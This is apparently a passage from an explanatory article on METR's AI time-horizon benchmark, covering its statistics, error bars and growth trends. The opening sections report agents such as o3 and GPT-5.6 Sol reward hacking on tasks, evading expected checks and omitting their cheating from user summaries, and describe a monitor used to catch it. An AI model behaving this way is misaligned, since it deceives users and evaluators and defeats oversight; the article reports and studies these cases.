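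The agents often seemed to know that they were breaking the rules. After o3 made a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, instructions did not stop the cheating. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a 2026 report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety nonprofit) that reproduces part of METR's results, reports a rate of 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs per wording, the increase could be chance.

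METR's human contractors rarely cheated in comparable ways, although METR paid them more for better scores. METR knew of only one case, apart from a few people who started their timers late.

It is sometimes hard to decide whether an attempt counts as cheating. On one programming task, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating because it looked like a habit learned in training, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether an agent can cheat with answers that do not exist. Reviewers may also need detailed knowledge of a task to tell a forbidden shortcut from a clever solution.

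By November 2025, METR's procedure had become more systematic. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to check 385 runs, and it flagged 27. Reviewers judged that 14 of these were real cheating and re-scored them as failures. This changed the scores of fewer than 4% of the runs but lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

The monitor had caught 95% of the cases in a collection of earlier cheating by other models. If it did as well on the new runs, it missed perhaps one case. But people had already discovered every case in that collection, so the 95% does not show how well the monitor finds kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed.

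### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

How METR scored cheating changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by a factor of about 1.4, which METR said did not affect its conclusions. Seven months later, it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon so much that METR could not give a reliable estimate. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct.

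METR's results can depend on how it scores runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose METR runs an agent six times on a task that takes a person 16 hours. The agent solves it properly once, fails once without cheating, and gets a passing score by cheating four times. METR can count the four cheating runs as failures, leave them out, or count them as successes. The table shows the success rate each choice would give in this example, and the time horizon METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol under each choice.

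| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 of 6 (17%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 1 of 2 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 5 of 6 (83%) | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures. This suits a reader who wants to know how often the agent does what the task asks. As a measure of capability, however, it assumes that the agent would have failed without cheating. That may be wrong, because an agent can cheat on a task it could have solved properly, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low.

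Leaving out the runs where the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well in them as in the remaining runs. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, most of the omitted runs would have been failures, and leaving them out would make the agent look too capable. It also discards a lot of evidence. METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks because it had classed every run on them as a cheating attempt. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

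Counting the runs as successes treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Finding one can take real skill, but METR's human times do not measure that skill. If a task takes a person 16 hours and the agent finds a hidden file with the answer, this method credits the agent with 16 hours of work. The result of more than 270 hours is therefore weak evidence of how much work the agent can do within the rules.

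All three treatments count runs with undetected cheating as successes, so even the 11.3-hour estimate may be too high. UK AISI's tests of the same model, summarised in OpenAI's system card, suggest that undetected cheating is a practical concern. On machine learning tasks with impossibly high targets, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. It often described its strategy as cheating in its reasoning, but played this down or left it out of its summary for the user. METR had access to the model's reasoning, which makes such cases easier to find.

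METR wrote that it did not consider any of the numbers "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Two of the three estimates are far above that, and the interval around the lowest extends past it too. Transformer compared the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots.

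METR's published summary omits the cheating rate and the share of the model's successes on long tasks that reviewers later judged illegitimate, so outsiders cannot tell how many re-scored runs account for the difference between the estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours. The number could be small, because the estimate depends on the suite's few very long tasks.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as the model itself, can affect the high cheating rate. UK AISI's results support some caution about attributing the rate to the model alone. In its tests of cybersecurity skills, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 15%. OpenAI suggested that the cheating METR saw may result from better instruction following and from training meant to make the model more persistent, which can lead it to keep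 pursuing a task by means the test does not allow.

A later model's score may be no easier to trust even if METR detects less cheating. METR warned in 2025 that if developers simply penalise the cheating they detect, models may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to find. It repeated the concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly open. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success and raise the model's time horizon.

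METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, and so would not fully automate AI R&D.

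## Calculating a time horizon and its margin of error

After scoring the runs, METR knows how long each task takes a person and what share of the agent's attempts at it succeeded. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time alone. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

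### Fitting the curve

The curve is easiest to describe in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 50% means odds of 1, and a chance of 80% means odds of 4. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

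The number a is the log-odds on a one-minute task, because log₂(1) is zero. The number b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the log-odds are zero, so a equals b × log₂(t), which gives:

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b) minutes

This method is called logistic regression. METR chooses the values of a and b that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable. It fits each agent separately, so testing a new model does not change an old model's result. To keep families of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. In a family of four, each task counts as half a task, so the family counts as two.

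Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from item response theory, a set of techniques that examiners use to work out how hard a question is from who answers it correctly. METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, rather than inferring it from the agents' results, so its time horizons are in minutes and hours. This assumes that human time is a good guide to how difficult a task is for agents.

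### A worked example: GPT-5

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 137 minutes (138 in a later METR table) and its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. The curve has only two unknowns, so these two figures are enough to reconstruct it.

At 25 minutes the odds are 4, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. At 137 minutes the log-odds are zero. The 137-minute task is 5.48 times as long as the 25-minute task, or about 2.45 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.386 over those 2.45 doublings, so b is about 0.565. Multiplying b by log₂(137), about 7.1, gives an a of about 4.01.

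An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, which is about 1.81 doublings of 137 minutes. The log-odds of success at that length are −1.81 × 0.565, or about −1.02, so the odds are about 0.36 and the chance of success is about 26%. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve.

| Human time | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
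| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

An agent's chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the time horizon. An agent with a time horizon of about two hours should complete some tasks that take a person a full day and fail some that take a few minutes.

### Why the 80% figure is not a separate measurement

METR calculates both the 50% and 80% time horizons from the same two numbers, a and b, which it estimates from all of the tasks together, so the 80% time horizon is not a separate test of how reliable the agent is on easier work. The curve is also symmetrical. GPT-5's 50% time horizon is 5.48 times its 80% time horizon, so its 20% time horizon must be 5.48 times its 50% time horizon, or about 12.5 hours, whether or not GPT-5 solved a fifth of the tasks of that length.

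If a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and the same on everything else, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% time horizon can fall. Kwa, writing for METR, called this a known limitation. In December 2025, METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% time horizon. METR attributed the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to a flatter curve, because the model did especially well on longer tasks. The 27-minute figure is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.5 was less reliable on half-hour tasks. Comparing the two models' success rates on tasks of about that length would be more direct.

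Occasional failures on very easy tasks that take seconds also flatten the best-fitting curve, which affects the estimates for tasks that take hours. This happens because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure to which the curve gave a 0.1% chance is penalised ten times as much as one to which it gave a 50% chance.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It counted every task under 15 minutes as a success and fitted the curve again. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

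METR tried other curves that are less sensitive to such failures. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. The error may be larger. Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% time horizons were off by an order of magnitude. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that Moss was right to use a "marginal" approach for the 80% figures, which averages over tasks of differing difficulty. METR's comparison did not settle the matter, because it left out statistical models in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

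In the original paper, 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% time horizons, so agents that sometimes completed long tasks were still unreliable on much shorter ones.

### Why METR reports no 99% time horizon

Some work is only worth handing to an agent that succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The formula will produce a 99% time horizon for any agent, and for GPT-5 it gives about 29 seconds. But that number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, because the suite contains too little evidence about rare failures.

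A hundred tasks are too few to distinguish an agent that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, because the first would fail about one task and the second about two. Kwa estimates that METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind of problem that causes the agent to fail in real use.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had scoring programs that rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% time horizon at zero. Such faults are a practical obstacle, because METR had to remove or repair dozens of tasks when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1.

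### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person needs. People often misread it as how long an agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and can often write a program in one go. An agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, or run for a whole day on a task and fail.

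A 50% time horizon of two hours also applies only to self-contained technical tasks like those in METR's suite, so the agent may not succeed at half of all two-hour jobs. Even within the suite, an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

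GPT-5's six attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of tasks. If each attempt had been a coin toss, this would have happened on about 3%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent and the fitted chances of success correct, this would have happened in about 60%.

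For an agent's user, this means that retrying helps on some tasks but not others, and that the agent's record on similar work can be a much better guide than its time horizon. For METR, it means that six runs on one task provide much less information than one run on each of six unrelated tasks.

### Where the error bars come from

METR has tested each agent on only a couple of hundred tasks, and a different selection would have given a different result. To estimate how different, it uses a method called the bootstrap, which creates many artificial versions of the test by repeatedly drawing tasks from the real one.

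METR first draws task families at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the real suite, so the same family can appear more than once or not at all. Within each drawn family, it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws individual runs. It then fits a new curve to this artificial dataset and records the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

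METR draws task families first because an agent that succeeds or fails at one task tends to do the same on related tasks. If METR drew all tasks independently, its results would vary too little between artificial datasets, and the estimate would look more precise than it is.

The intervals are wide even when the tasks are well matched to the model. According to Kwa, they have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models attempt mostly the same tasks and so share some errors. For example, if METR picked unusually easy two-hour tasks, it would overestimate every model with a time horizon near two hours. Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

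The number of tasks near a model's time horizon affects the margin of error more than the size of the whole suite does. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), shash42 pointed out that the best models' time horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. Hundreds of results on tasks that take seconds do little to show whether a model's time horizon is two hours or four.

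### Why the error bars widen near saturation

A test is saturated when the strongest models solve most of its hardest tasks. Scores on an ordinary benchmark then bunch together near the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation makes its confidence interval very wide instead.

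To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly solves and longer tasks that it mostly fails. Suppose a suite has six tasks of more than 16 hours and the agent fails four of them. In some of the artificial datasets, the two tasks it solved will appear several times and most of the four failures will be missing. With so few failures on long tasks, the curve may not fall to 50% until task length reaches several days. The opposite error is smaller because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks that the agent reliably solves. The upper end of the interval therefore moves away from the estimate much faster than the lower end.

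METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the model's time horizon could be above 20 hours, given its scores on other benchmarks and METR's own experience of using it, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule this out. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

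The additional long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the margin of error. METR's new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours, so the upper end was now only 2.3 times the estimate. But the improvement did not last. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

That month METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gave the interval as 6 hours to nearly 98. David Rein of METR wrote publicly, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

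In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR wrote "at least" because of the limits of its task suite, but it had not ruled out lower values, since the interval begins at about half that figure. On the same day, it added its warning about results above 16 hours to its measurements page. The longest task in the suite takes people about 30 hours, so the interval's upper end depends on extending the curve well past any length that METR had tested.

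METR had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, not the one Anthropic launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a statistical consultant's post, used the launch version's other benchmark results to predict a time horizon of about 40 hours, which it noted was far beyond what the suite could measure. Saturation can therefore hide a real difference between two versions of a model, as well as make a single result uncertain.

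### Errors that the intervals leave out

The bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include. It does not account for the choice of curve, errors in the human times or mistakes in the calculation. In March 2026, METR found that its software had mistakenly been penalizing steep curves, a common technique called regularization, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat.

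For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its time horizon. The penalty made the curve decline too slowly from the model's high success rates on these tasks, so the curve reached 50% at too long a task length and the time horizon was overestimated. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than its time horizon, and the penalty tended to make the estimate too short. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, and its interval became 5 to 66 hours.

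METR also tested how much other choices affected its results. It focused on Opus 4.6, whose estimate depended most on assumptions because its time horizon was the longest at the time.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate, with the mistaken penalty | About 14 hours 30 minutes |
| Corrected estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Corrected, with an adjustment for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
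| Corrected, using only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The adjustment for human times addresses an effect that is strongest for the longest tasks. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, so a model that solves those tasks gets credit for more work than it did.

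METR cannot remove these errors in the human times, so it estimated their effect by adding more. It made the times progressively noisier, found that the time horizon of Opus 4.6 rose on average, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the result without any noise. This method is rough, since the extra noise had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the time horizon in others. In a simpler test, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. That lowered recent models' time horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few badly overestimated tasks do not explain the high results.

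The result for private tasks has a different cause. METR had published all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite, and Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on them. It succeeded in every attempt at three of them, which Opus 4.5 had solved 0%, 25% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. If so, removing the tasks discards real successes, and the 40% drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

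All of these alternatives lower the estimate, but the true value could still be 12 hours or more. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts, for example, raises time horizons and would offset much of the reduction. The alternative results for Opus 4.6 lie inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its analysis choices.

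### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount, whatever its original length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes should therefore add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They compared their work with a version of METR's curve in which all models share the same slope b and differ only in a. METR had already found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than its standard one. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, called a spline, that can be steep at some lengths and flat at others:

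ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂(t))

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It cannot decrease as tasks get longer, and it is the same for every model. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

Their fuller version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty combines the value that f predicts from its human time, an amount shared across its task family, and an amount specific to the task. To calculate a model's chance of success at a given length, they average over the difficulties that a task of that length might have. The fuller version also accounts for how repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way, so a task with many runs does not get too much weight.

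Nguyen and Fithian found that f, which relates a task's length to its difficulty for AI, is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 4 minutes to 15, while the same proportional increase at longer lengths requires a much larger improvement. Their chart shows that models with these two time horizons have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

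They do not explain the flat stretch. It may be partly due to the time METR's contractors needed to get started on short tasks. If this overhead varies a lot, human time is a poorer guide to the task's difficulty.

A more flexible curve will always fit existing data at least as well, so Nguyen and Fithian tested each version's predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. They scored the predictions with four measures, such as the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, and weighted the task families in three ways, which made 12 comparisons. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line in all 12.

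Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the estimates for recent models such as Opus 4.6, and it does not reduce their uncertainty. For most individual models, there is too little data to show that the new curve predicts better.

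Nguyen and Fithian suggest two checks for any time horizon. The first is whether human time predicts difficulty, which they test by comparing the steepness of f to the spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Human time is a good predictor across METR's whole suite but a poor one between 2 and 30 minutes. The second check is whether equal increases in time horizon represent equal increases in difficulty. The flat stretch of f shows that they do not. Both checks assume that METR's tasks resemble real work and that its human times are meaningful, so passing them would not answer objections to those assumptions.

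The reanalysis also produced a score for each model's overall ability, separate from its time horizon. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected time horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of models' relative ability, even where they misstate the length of task a model completes half the time. For GPT-4-era models, they are more reliable for ranking the models than for judging whether one could do a ten-minute job.

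The time horizon of a stronger model depends mainly on the curve beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian had no data. They see no reason to assume that the curve will stay straight there. If difficulty levels off among very long tasks, a small improvement in a model could add weeks to its time horizon, and if difficulty rises more steeply, a large improvement could add only a few hours. The longer tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 make it possible to measure stronger models, but interpreting the results requires running the same checks on the new tasks.

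## Reading the growth trend across models

METR's chart is best known for its slope, which gives the doubling time, or how long the longest time horizon among leading models takes to double. METR calculates the doubling time from many models, so it can be roughly right even when each model's time horizon is uncertain by a factor of two.

### How METR calculates a doubling time

METR takes the models that were among the best when they came out and plots each one's 50% time horizon against its release date. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height. METR then fits a straight line to the points. If h is the time horizon, d is the number of days since some starting date and D is the doubling time in days, the line is:

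log₂(h) = c + d / D

The number c sets the height of the line. Every D days, the right-hand side rises by one, so the time horizon doubles.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles. On Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026, the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an increase of 2.4 doublings. Anthropic released the two models nine months apart, so the time horizon doubled about every 113 days. An error in either measurement directly affects this estimate, so METR uses 17 leading models on the original suite and 11 on the enlarged one.

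Suppose every human time in the suite is ten times too long, so the true time horizons are a tenth of the published ones. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so c falls by 3.3 and D stays the same. Models still reach any given time horizon, but 3.3 doublings later. At seven months per doubling, that is a delay of about 23 months, which is why *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the effect of a tenfold error at only around two years. At the faster rate METR reported in November 2026, the delay would be one year.

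An error that varies with task length changes the slope of the growth trend. METR's comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, may contain such an error. METR found a doubling time of under three months on those repairs, less than half the figure for its own tasks. But the human times were annotators' estimates, and a small check by METR suggested that they were too low for the quickest repairs and about right for the longer ones. Underestimating the quickest repairs exaggerates the differences in length between tasks, which makes growth look faster. The comparison supports rapid growth in time horizons, but it is weak evidence for a doubling time as short as three months.

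### How tasks and starting dates change the figure

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods on both the original and enlarged suites, with 95% confidence intervals for some of them.

| Models released | Original suite (170 tasks) | Enlarged suite (228 tasks) |
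|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement over the whole period is less impressive than it looks, because both calculations use the same results for the earliest models. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged suite, partly because these models would have needed a different scaffold, so it reused their old results. Those results strongly affect the slope because they are at one end of the line.

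The new tasks raised the estimated growth rate since 2023. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original suite (four doublings) and 59 times on the enlarged suite (nearly six). The two models are 21 months apart, so the doubling time between them is about 159 days on the original suite and 109 days on the enlarged one.

METR's new figure of 131 days lies inside the old confidence interval, but this is only mildly reassuring. The interval covers the variation expected from a completely different set of tasks. The two suites share about 155 tasks, so their results should have been closer than the interval alone would suggest. METR considers the enlarged suite an improvement and accepts that it measures a slightly different trend.

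A later starting date shortens the doubling time on both suites. This could reflect progress speeding up, but a shorter period also contains fewer models, and one strong release near its end can change the slope. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year and 185 for 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much. Five months later, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the original suite, shorter than either of Greenblatt's estimates. Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of nearly five hours, had come out in between.

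Other measures suggest that progress sped up. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined four measures of AI capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them. The acceleration seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI cautioned that it might not extend beyond tasks with answers that are easy to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated recent progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

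### METR's update of November 2026

METR stopped adding models to the old chart after Claude Mythos Preview in May, with the enlarged task suite nearly saturated. After testing Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR wrote that it needed more hard tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues published results on new tasks on 20 November 2026, focusing on public models and abilities relevant to AI R&D. They found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

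The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Estimates are hard to avoid for such long tasks, because timing several professionals on weeks of work would be slow and expensive. The 27-hour figure therefore probably depends heavily on estimated human times, as METR's earlier results for strong models did.

The 27-hour figure also cannot simply be added to the old chart. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Reaching 27 hours in a year would take about 2.3 doublings, or one every five months, which is slower than the doubling every 3.6 months that METR found. The most likely explanation is that the same model has a somewhat different time horizon on the new tasks. The wide margins of error could also explain the mismatch, as could the focus on public models, since the leading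 companies have stronger models they have not released.

The doubling time in METR's original chart was seven months, not the four months that Newsroom America attributes to it. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

The results were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if METR's bar is lower than what its staff would find useful. If so, models had improved a good deal at designing evaluations but had not yet produced one that METR would want to use.

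In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 did well on hard software tasks but badly on an open-ended research task. The model focused on poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

One explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check an answer within seconds. It is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because the result may take months and people may disagree about whether it was good.

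The same difficulty affects measurement, because METR can score fewer attempts if experts have to judge each one, and the experts' standards may differ or change over time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on tasks scored this way will remain hard to establish. METR's evidence of improvement on them is therefore much less precise than the 3.6-month figure, which mainly describes software tasks.

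### Training on similar tasks

Developers could raise their models' time horizons by training them on work that resembles METR's tasks. The tasks are mostly private, but METR has published a short description of each one in HCAST, its largest set. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 noted that most of the tasks that take people about 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. A developer could generate practice problems like these or pay a supplier to write them. The original suite had so few tasks of about this length that solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

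The post's concern is that METR measures the skills developers are trying hardest to improve, so progress elsewhere may be slower. Companies have commercial reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI has said that it targets these skills in its Codex models. The post does not accuse companies of doing this to look better on the chart.

Despite this objection, the trend still describes progress on checkable technical work. Companies that train a model to do machine learning engineering do get a model that is better at it, which matters to anyone concerned about AI speeding up AI research. But the objection is a good reason not to apply the doubling time to other kinds of work, and results on the judgement tasks strengthen it, because models were weakest on the tasks that are hardest to train for. Models had improved on those tasks too, which suggests that some of the progress carries over,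 though METR cannot say at what rate.

Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is much slower in real use. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

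Part of this gap comes from the extrapolations, which METR did not make. One put the leading models' 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours at the much easier standard of 50% success, and its 80% time horizons have usually been several times shorter than its 50% ones. The extrapolation therefore seems to have been too high even for METR's own kind of task, so its mismatch with OpenAI's data does not show that METR's measurements were wrong.

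### Whether the method produces the trend

Shash42 also suspected that the steady growth was an artefact of METR's calculations. He recalculated the time horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it had solved and assuming that every model's fitted curve had the same slope. The horizons still grew exponentially. He suggested that once METR had chosen an S-shaped curve, a new model that solved one more task was almost bound to continue the trend.

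A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the S-shaped curve was not responsible for the exponential growth in time horizons. The growth was still exponential when the employee refitted the data with a deliberately crude straight line. Another commenter had estimated each model's success rate at a given length using only tasks of about that length, which widened the margins of error but produced a similar overall trend. Shash42 then wrote that he was now more inclined to think the choice of curve didn't matter.

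The METR employee offered a different explanation. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, so there are about as many between one and two hours as between two and four. Models' overall scores on these tasks rise by a roughly constant amount each year, and longer tasks are consistently harder for them. Steady gains in score therefore produce repeated doublings in the length of task a model can do. This also explains why shash42 could recover the trend from accuracy alone, since one can roughly estimate that length from a model's overall accuracy on such a suite.

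None of this guarantees that time horizons will keep growing. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates time horizons without using release dates. It uses the dates only to plot the models on the chart. If developers had spent a year releasing models that solved no additional tasks, the chart would have been flat for that year, whatever curve METR used.

The choice of models has some effect on the trend. METR fits its line to models that were at or near the top when they came out, and it skipped others on the enlarged suite because they were unlikely to change the trend. A line through successive leaders can level off but can hardly slope downwards, so the informative part is how steeply it rises. The selection also means the doubling time describes the best available models, and a typical model may be well behind them.

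### Whether equal steps in length are equal steps in ability

The employee's explanation leaves open whether the steady rise in scores or the exponential rise in time horizons better describes how fast AI is improving. A commenter on shash42's post compared three models' overall accuracy on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was about three times that of o3. A sceptic could describe the same results as a gain of nine percentage points from a year of enormous investment. The commenter doubted that Opus 4.5 was really three times as capable.

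Time horizons have a practical meaning that accuracy lacks, because accuracy depends on how many easy tasks the test includes. But a doubling in task length does not necessarily require the same improvement in a model each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

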